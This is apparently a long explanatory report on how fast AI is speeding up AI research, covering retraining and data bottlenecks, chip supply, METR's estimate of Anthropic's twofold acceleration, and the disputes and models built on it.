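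In a separate note on retraining, Davidson estimates how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. He starts from a rough guess that, once AI does all the research, software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, so the company needs one more doubling, which it uses to shorten the training run instead of improving the model. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%. Retraining matters much more in a more extreme scenario, where the company needs two doublings instead of one.

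The calculation assumes that a company can halve the length of a training run by dividing the work among enough chips. If the company can't do this, Davidson says that retraining could slow an explosion much more.

His spreadsheet models also give longer delays. These delays run from full automation of AI research until capabilities become infinite in the equations. Real progress would reach some limit first.

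| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 30 days | Months if it takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here because AI takes over the research suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. The 20% estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs before progress gets that fast. The spreadsheets may even be too optimistic, because they assume a company can keep adding training to the same model every day and never has to discard it and wait for a new one.

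Some progress doesn't require a large new training run. Engineers can improve a finished model's instructions, give it better tools, make it run faster or train it a little further. Forethought cites an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often improved performance in particular domains more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But Eth and Davidson accept that such methods might not sustain progress for long, and post-training has been getting longer.

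### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the parameters that a thief could copy). He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

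*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure for the effect on AI progress. A model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months, a run that starts six weeks late starts with algorithms that are 17% more efficient.

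Anthropic loses the new model's help with research during the delay. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would set research back about 2.4 days. If it made research 50% faster, the setback would be 14 days. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures model, but it shows how weeks without a new model can delay research by only days, and why the result depends on how much the new model improves on the current one.

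The delay would also matter more if Anthropic stopped its experiments, or if a dangerous capability could come only from a new large run. In the second case, the capability would arrive close to six weeks late. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment. The reassignment could slow capabilities research more than the late start does, and the estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay.

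A shorter delay has a larger effect if it applies to every model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model to see how much this would delay superintelligence, and Lifland reports its results for two earlier milestones:

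| Wait before using each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays add up because an AI model that reaches researchers late makes the next one late too. They total months, not years, because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

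### Data from outside the company

AI companies can produce a lot of training data themselves, such as programming problems with automatic tests. Other data depends on people outside the company. A finished financial model doesn't show how the analyst built it, so OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build new ones as training data. A computer also can't generate the true result of a medical treatment or a sales campaign, so collecting that data means waiting for patients to recover or customers to decide.

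Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, examines how a shortage of data could slow AI down. He thinks such a shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few records of good research judgement, and skills they learn in one kind of practice task still transfer poorly to others. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens, or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

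Davidson is more sceptical that data would stop an explosion once AI can do the research. The most obvious reason to expect a data bottleneck is that progress has depended on rapidly growing amounts of training data, which can't continue. He answers that algorithmic progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. He thinks scale-dependent algorithms could very plausibly block an explosion, but he counts this as a shortage of compute.

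A second objection is that companies have improved data quality by filtering out the worst data and paying experts for more of the best, and neither method works for an AI that is already better than the experts. Such an AI would have to produce demonstrations better than any it had seen, for example by thinking for much longer than usual about each one. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it. People already build practice tasks that they couldn't do themselves.

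Davidson's third worry is that AI could struggle to use its own discoveries. Today's models know the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If AI invents something equally important, there will be only a few papers about it, written by the inventor. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes, so those papers won't teach them the method as they would a human researcher. An AI that matched people at today's methods could therefore be worse than people at the methods that replace them. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax" and thinks companies can overcome it by generating large amounts of artificial practice material or by making models learn from less data.

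Davidson concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He reasons that they would slow every stage about equally. In his example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the data problems make each stage 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still much faster.

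This depends on the handicap being a multiple of the time each stage takes. If every stage instead needs a fixed period for collecting data from the outside world, the result is different. The table adds a third stage that would take about a week, and assumes a fixed period of three months:

| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data problems | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
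| Each stage takes 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months |
| Each stage needs 3 more months | 7 months | 4 months | 3.25 months |

In the last row, progress still speeds up, but no stage can take less than three months. This follows from Amdahl's law, because data collection is the part that does not speed up. If more capable systems need feedback from longer tasks, that minimum could grow.

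The best argument against Davidson is that judging research well requires this kind of slow feedback. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will appear only once people use AI throughout the economy. The post splits research judgement into two skills. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large model, which a company can check by training the large model. The other is knowing whether a better score means a more useful model, which a company can learn only from real use.

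In the post's forecasting model, AI improves quickly at the first skill. AI would outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if it improved as quickly at the second skill, and by February 2029 if it improved at a sixth of that rate. The one-sixth rate is an assumption, and progress still accelerates under it, but the 20-month delay is long compared with the few months that an explosion takes in some of Davidson's scenarios.

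A reader of Davidson's essay makes the related point that keeping good judgement while a field changes requires learning from very few examples. If AI can't do that before it starts inventing new methods, people will have to keep supplying the judgement. Davidson expects a company to solve such problems by studying its AI researchers closely, since it can watch them work all day, and by asking its human experts for help. That seems reasonable for work inside the company, but less convincing for qualities that only outside users can judge.

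### Learning other people's jobs

AI research doesn't require much data about fields such as plumbing or insurance, so an AI that had mastered it might still know little about most jobs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic value, so in its model the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones doing so.

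Davidson expects the gap to close quickly, because an explosion would produce much better ways of learning. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning method. Human learning likewise evolved for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for physics. A learning method that AI develops on digital tasks could therefore also work for physical ones, and companies could test whether it does.

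Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, producing about 300 years of experience in four months. This would provide enough data, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for the results of long projects. A thousand four-month recordings contain no complete two-year project, and they don't show whether a decision made in the first week turned out well after three years. Older records could fill part of the gap, but they rarely include everything that people saw and considered at the time.

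Companies may also refuse to share what they know, since sharing it would help an AI that their competitors can buy. Davidson gives an example of three sandwich firms that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9, or $3 each if split equally. But if only two sold, the third would earn $4 because everyone else would need what it had. Each firm therefore has a reason to refuse to sell.

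Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. He expects AI companies to offer exclusive deals, in which a model trained on a firm's data works only for that firm, and he expects competition to make these deals hard to refuse. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion. That may be possible for jobs with quick feedback, but a year leaves little time for delays from slow feedback, regulation or firms that don't trust the arrangement.

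### Chips, factories and power

So far the stock of chips has stayed fixed. If AI also helps to improve hardware, there are three feedback loops, and they work at very different speeds:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before AI research benefits | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Experiments, and often a training run | Days to months |
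| Chip design | The amount of computing each chip can do | Factories make the new chips and data centres install them | A year or more |
| Chip production | The number of chips made each year | Companies build factories, machinery and power supplies | Several years |

Forethought reports an estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research. For the graphics chips used in AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022, so a doubling of cumulative spending made computing about 32 times cheaper. Both figures may be somewhat too high, but they are far above the figure of about one that Ho and Whitfill found for AI software.

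Chips take months to manufacture, however high the returns. A modern chip goes through many hundreds of steps in order, which typically takes around three months, and then has to be packaged and tested. Suppose that a new generation of chips takes 30 months, with 18 for design and 12 for making, testing and installing the first large batch. If AI made design ten times faster, the whole project would take 13.8 months, which is about 2.2 times faster. Speeding up design alone could never bring the total below 12 months.

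A better chip design has the advantage that existing factories can often make it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. At that rate, the chips added in a year have 2.3 times the computing power of all the chips that existed at the start of it. If a new design made each added chip twice as powerful, the total would grow 5.6-fold instead, though the chips already in data centres wouldn't get any faster.

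Making more chips takes longer. A factory for the most advanced chips usually takes two to four years to build and equip, and the firms that supply its machines have to expand too. A large data centre often takes one to two years, though companies have sometimes been quicker in existing buildings. Power can take longer if the site needs a new power plant or grid connection. AI could help with planning and perhaps eventually, through robots, with construction, but the first robots would have to come from factories that people built.

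Revenue connects the loops, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better again. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at AI companies. They expect these larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and note that power, capital or economic growth could limit the supply of compute. A single company with more revenue can buy chips straight away, but higher spending across all companies mostly raises prices until production catches up.

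For the next year or two, the supply of chips depends largely on factories and power projects that companies have already started. The AI Futures model and ronbodkin's version of it therefore use a fixed forecast in which compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, however fast AI improves. ronbodkin considers this reasonable over about two years unless the market crashes.

Even without help from AI, this growth would keep raising the ceiling that compute puts on the pace of research, because the ceiling in the CES formula is proportional to research compute. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace. If research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, that ceiling would rise to about 19 times today's pace after one year and 62 times after two.

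New hardware matters more the longer an intelligence explosion lasts. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the stock of chips would grow by only about 35% in three months, but almost fivefold in the 16 months of Davidson's middle scenario with 100-day training runs. Longer waits for training or data therefore allow more new hardware to arrive.

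## How much faster AI companies are measured to be moving

How fast a company's models improve reflects the combined effect of all these bottlenecks. METR studied this speed at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try those models themselves.

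Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that somebody can grade. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team was not unanimous, and METR said that a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

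Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

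### An index rising 1.9 times as fast

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the more basic problem that ability has no natural unit. Nobody can observe whether a rise from 120 to 130 on such an index is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. The answer depends on how the statistician assumes task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

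The estimate also depends on which models are included. Data from released models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, rather than a lasting change in pace. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which it dated by when most employees could start using them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump much harder to believe.

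A mixture of the two is still possible. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. If so, part of the past year's gain won't recur. dprkay also suspects that some of the points are earlier and later versions of the same model, which would mean the chart has fewer independent observations than points.

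Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, in which case its true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the estimate for Anthropic alone may be the better measure.

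Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible next to the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company must treat its progress as dramatically accelerated if capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its stock market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models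 as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### AI's share of the acceleration

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8 and everything else 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

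The interviews support both kinds of explanation. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to arrive at 80%.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This finding bears more directly on Amdahl's law than METR's others, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. It is compatible with the law, since a company moving at twice its old pace may still be far below its maximum speed, or may be able to afford more of whatever runs short.

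### From a doubling back to a tenfold uplift

If research labour is only one input to progress, AI must have sped up that labour by much more than it sped up overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates the labour speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backwards in three steps.

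The first step is to separate the contributions of algorithms and training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose effective compute used to grow by 10 units a year on a logarithmic scale, with 4 from training compute and 6 from algorithms. If total growth doubles to 20 and training compute still contributes 4, algorithms have to contribute 16, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3, which is right if training compute contributed between a third and a half of the earlier growth. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

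Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given a reason to prefer the lower part of that range. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan gives no percentage, but if training compute had supplied only a fifth of the earlier growth, algorithms would have to improve 2.25 times as fast to double the total, instead of 2.5 to 3 times.

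Cotra's second step separates research labour from research compute. She uses a Cobb–Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Labour therefore has to become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so an uplift that doubled the pace at first would not be enough to keep it doubled several months later. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and chips made up for this. The number of people is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10 today and calls the estimate very uncertain.

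| Quantity | Assumption | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right | 2 |
| Algorithmic progress | Training compute grows at its old rate | 2 to 3 |
| Research labour, at the start | Labour and research compute matter equally | 4 to 9 |
| Research labour, today | Ideas have become harder to find | About 10 |

The second step adds the most in percentage terms unless the true figure is near the bottom of Cotra's range. It depends somewhat on the weights. Ryan Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, would lower the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4.

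The third step is much more sensitive. Suppose algorithms normally triple in efficiency every year, and each further improvement takes more effort in proportion to the efficiency already reached, which is roughly what Ho and Whitfill's estimate of returns implies. After six months at double the normal pace, algorithms are 1.73 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so the next improvement takes 1.73 times the effort. With no extra chips, labour has to rise by the square of 1.73, or threefold, and the required uplift goes from 4 to 12. At triple the normal pace, the required uplift would go from 9 to 81. After only two months, the range would be about 6 to 19. Cotra's figure of 10 is reasonable if AI's large contribution is recent, but a difference of a few months changes the answer greatly.

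### What a tenfold uplift would mean

Cotra compares having ten times the labour to each researcher reading, thinking, talking and typing ten times as fast, so that they experience ten days for every day that passes outside. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten wouldn't be equivalent, because ten people get in each other's way. Greenblatt used the same idea earlier in 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A "serial labor acceleration" of 4 means a company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with employees who worked without AI at four times the normal speed, meetings included. At the time, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4.

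Cotra points out that 10 is surprisingly close to the average that Anthropic's staff reported in October, when they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But that average comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

There are reasons to discount it. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. People also tend to report their speed on the tasks they do with AI, whereas Cotra's figure covers everything that slows a researcher down. In METR's survey of technical workers, people estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Anthropic's staff have better models and use them more, so their true figure is probably higher,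 but the survey doesn't support a figure of 12.

With the 4-to-6 split between compute and algorithms, a genuine twelvefold uplift would at first make algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.5 times as fast. An uplift of 2.5, Kwa's central estimate, would make overall progress 1.35 times as fast. So staff can feel twelve times faster while their company moves about twice as fast. The uplift estimates of 2.5 and 10 do conflict, although Kwa's data are several months older and his estimate counts only help with code.

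### Tadepalli's objection

Cotra's argument assumes that Anthropic did not speed up the growth of its research compute. Karthik Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have been foolish not to, because in Greenblatt's model a company whose research labour triples should also triple its research compute if chip prices stay steady.

Progress then becomes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast. Labour contributes a factor of 1.83 and chips a factor of 1.64. In logarithms, which make the two contributions add up, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and chips for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI. AI's share falls to 44%, research compute accounts for 36%, and the other 20% stays unexplained.

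The interviews fit this account. An AI-written summary of the post, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), includes several of the remarks Tadepalli cites. One researcher says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another credits "claudification" with letting people try many more experiments at once. A third says they are limited only by ideas and compute and are "no longer bottlenecked on code". Trying ten ideas takes roughly ten times as many chips as trying one, unless the tests get smaller.

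METR rules out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that it doesn't rule out research compute. METR expects no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this, and thinks the reason is that Anthropic can add more. Kaplan's statement is consistent with Tadepalli's view, since he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though algorithms have driven most of the gains.

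Tadepalli concedes that his assumption of a steady chip price is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers, and both become more expensive the more it needs. If the cost of additional compute rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, a company with three times the labour would increase its research compute only about 1.4-fold, and AI's share of the joint gain would rise from 55% to about 80%. Tadepalli thinks such a steep increase is unlikely. He adds that if labour and compute are complements, as the remark about being limited by compute suggests, AI's share would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with every doubling.

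Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to research. AI would account for 80% of the joint gain only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, because he expects leading companies to review every month how they divide their compute.

A much higher weight on labour, around 90%, would also restore most of the acceleration credited to AI. But AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a lower weight instead. With the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, AI's share of the acceleration would be only about 27%.

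A harder problem for Tadepalli is that growth in compute is not new. According to Josh You, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Growth at the old rate was already contributing to the old pace of progress, so research compute can explain an acceleration only if it has grown faster than before. Total spending can't show this because it includes the cost of serving customers. Tadepalli infers the faster growth from what a sensible company would do. Monthly figures on how Anthropic has divided its compute since 2024 could confirm it.

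The dispute over 80% and 44% is partly about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra chips. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done so because Anthropic had a use for those chips only once AI was supplying more experiments. In the tripling example, a company that lost its AI but kept its chips would slow down by a factor of 1.83. If it would never have bought the extra chips without AI, the right comparison is with a company that has neither AI nor the extra chips, and AI is responsible for the whole factor of 3. Both answers are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether to limit research compute needs to know what the chips contribute, and Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for the AI Futures Project's proposed caps.

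His objection also undermines Cotra's tenfold figure. If research compute rose in step with AI labour, the second step is unnecessary, and labour only had to become two to three times as productive at the start, rather than four to nine times. The third step would still raise that figure, but by less, because extra chips would supply part of the extra effort.

### Discoveries outside the companies

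If AI is speeding up the search for better algorithms, some of the effect might be visible in public. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the rate of discovery changed around January 2026.

Security flaws showed by far the sharpest rise:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
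|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over networks) | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI gets explicit credit for finding many of the flaws in the two smaller projects but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. The number of disclosed flaws also overstates the change in how many flaws attackers exploit, which matters more. In the first half of 2026, disclosed flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, however, so the 10% figure may catch up.

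Mathematics had also sped up, though it was hard to say by how much. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a public archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but submissions are a better measure of how much mathematicians write than of how much they discover. AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists in roughly the first seven months of the year. The study called this weak evidence, but it came out before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, so its count of famous problems is now much too low.

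Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to what AI companies do. They followed seven long-running measures, including the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware and the speed of a commercial optimisation package. The most relevant is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. AI is credited with five of the improvements, which account for a fairly small part of the total. Progress has been steadier since September 2025, and some entrants may have used AI without saying so.

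Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model, run very cheaply, had beaten the best known results on five optimisation problems. Spending is one possible explanation. People have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them, but nobody has spent nearly as much on a chess program.

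Another is secrecy, since an AI company that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. Companies' announcements describe gains on single components, such as an OpenAI improvement that made one of its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. The public record therefore can't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, but it does show that access to good AI models has not been enough to speed up every search for better algorithms, even where a computer can score the result.

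### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published figures on its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company saw no significant speedup, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Secrecy can't explain this result, because the figures are the company's own. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

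About 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. If the other 12% were of average size and took no human time, while the 88% took as long as before, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. The real gain is surely larger, because AI also saves time on changes that people steer. But the 88% figure shows that a company can have AI write most of its code and still need its engineers for most changes.

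Internal data on task length suggest the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with forecasts based on benchmarks. If the benchmark trend continues to September 2026, AI will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. On real work inside the companies, Naam finds that the figure is about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times lower) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times lower). Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower those figures. Even so, a capability index built from benchmarks can rise quickly while AI's reliability on a company's own work improves much more slowly, so METR's restriction to well-specified tasks matters a great deal.

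Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used an index of their own models' capabilities, so their results are easier to compare than a poll and a benchmark. Some of the difference comes from the baseline, since each company compares itself with its own past and Anthropic's includes the slow stretch before late 2025, but some of it is probably real. If every leading company had doubled its pace, including their models should not have cut METR's estimate to 1.4. Either the other companies sped up less, or low early scores exaggerate Anthropic's gain. The lower end of METR's range, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from no significant speedup.

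In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, which sounds like a reversal. His company may have changed its view after new results, or he may have meant the pace of releases, which can rise while capabilities improve at the same yearly rate. The two statements can also both be true of the same period. Suppose ideas had become so much harder to find that the company's progress would have slowed to 70% of its old pace without AI. If AI made up the missing 30%, it would be a major factor, and the index would still rise in a straight line.

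## Whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating

If AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, the pace could keep rising, settle at the new level, or fall back as ideas get harder to find. Forecasting an intelligence explosion therefore requires estimating how large the first speedup is, whether it then grows or fades, and where it stops. A bottleneck can determine where the speedup stops without affecting its initial size or whether it then grows or fades.

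Suppose AI takes over all the research at a company, and algorithms immediately start improving eight times as fast as before. More efficient algorithms let the company run more AI researchers, but further improvements get harder to find, so the pace doubles with every fourfold gain in efficiency. But the company's chips can test only 16 times as many ideas as AI produces at the start.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Pace with unlimited chips | Pace with the chip limit |
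|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 256 | 128 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 4 |

Both columns are the same until efficiency has grown 16-fold, so measuring the pace before then can't reveal the limit. After that, progress slows because the number of tests stays the same while ideas keep getting harder to find. But it doesn't fall back to the pace of human researchers until algorithms are about 16,000 times as efficient as at the start.

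### When growth feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. Their condition for this is that the total elasticity of new progress to existing progress exceeds one. This means that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the amount of new progress per month by more than 1%, so the growth rate goes up. If new progress rises by less than 1%, the growth rate goes down.

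Existing progress affects new progress in two ways:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research)

The direct effect is usually well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and the improved AI then finds better algorithms.

Take a direct effect of 0.4, and suppose that algorithms 1% more efficient make AI 2% more capable. If AI that is 1% more capable speeds up research by 0.4%, the total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.2. If it speeds up research by only 0.2%, the total is 0.8. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes six months:

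| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months |

At 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 46 months. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to approach zero rapidly. If every new generation of AI takes at least a month, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

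The condition for acceleration doesn't depend on whether AI does all of the research. At an elasticity of 0.8, research would slow down even if it were fully automated, so automation alone isn't enough to produce Good's explosion. Partly automated research would accelerate, at least for a while, if the elasticity were 1.2.

The elasticity can also change. In the example with limited chips, it is 1.5 until the chips run short and 0.5 afterwards. The elasticity falls gradually if the inputs can partly replace each other. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency gives the company 2% more AI labour, and AI labour and a fixed amount of research compute combine with equal weights, as in Amdahl's law.

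| AI labour | Algorithmic efficiency | Total elasticity | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.04 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The acceleration ends once labour has tripled, when the pace is only 14% above its starting level. A measurement of 1.5 at the start would therefore show that progress was accelerating, but not that the acceleration would continue.

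Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" when AI improves only some of the algorithms a model needs. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.82 times as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A kernel that already reaches 50% of its chip's peak performance can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing networks.

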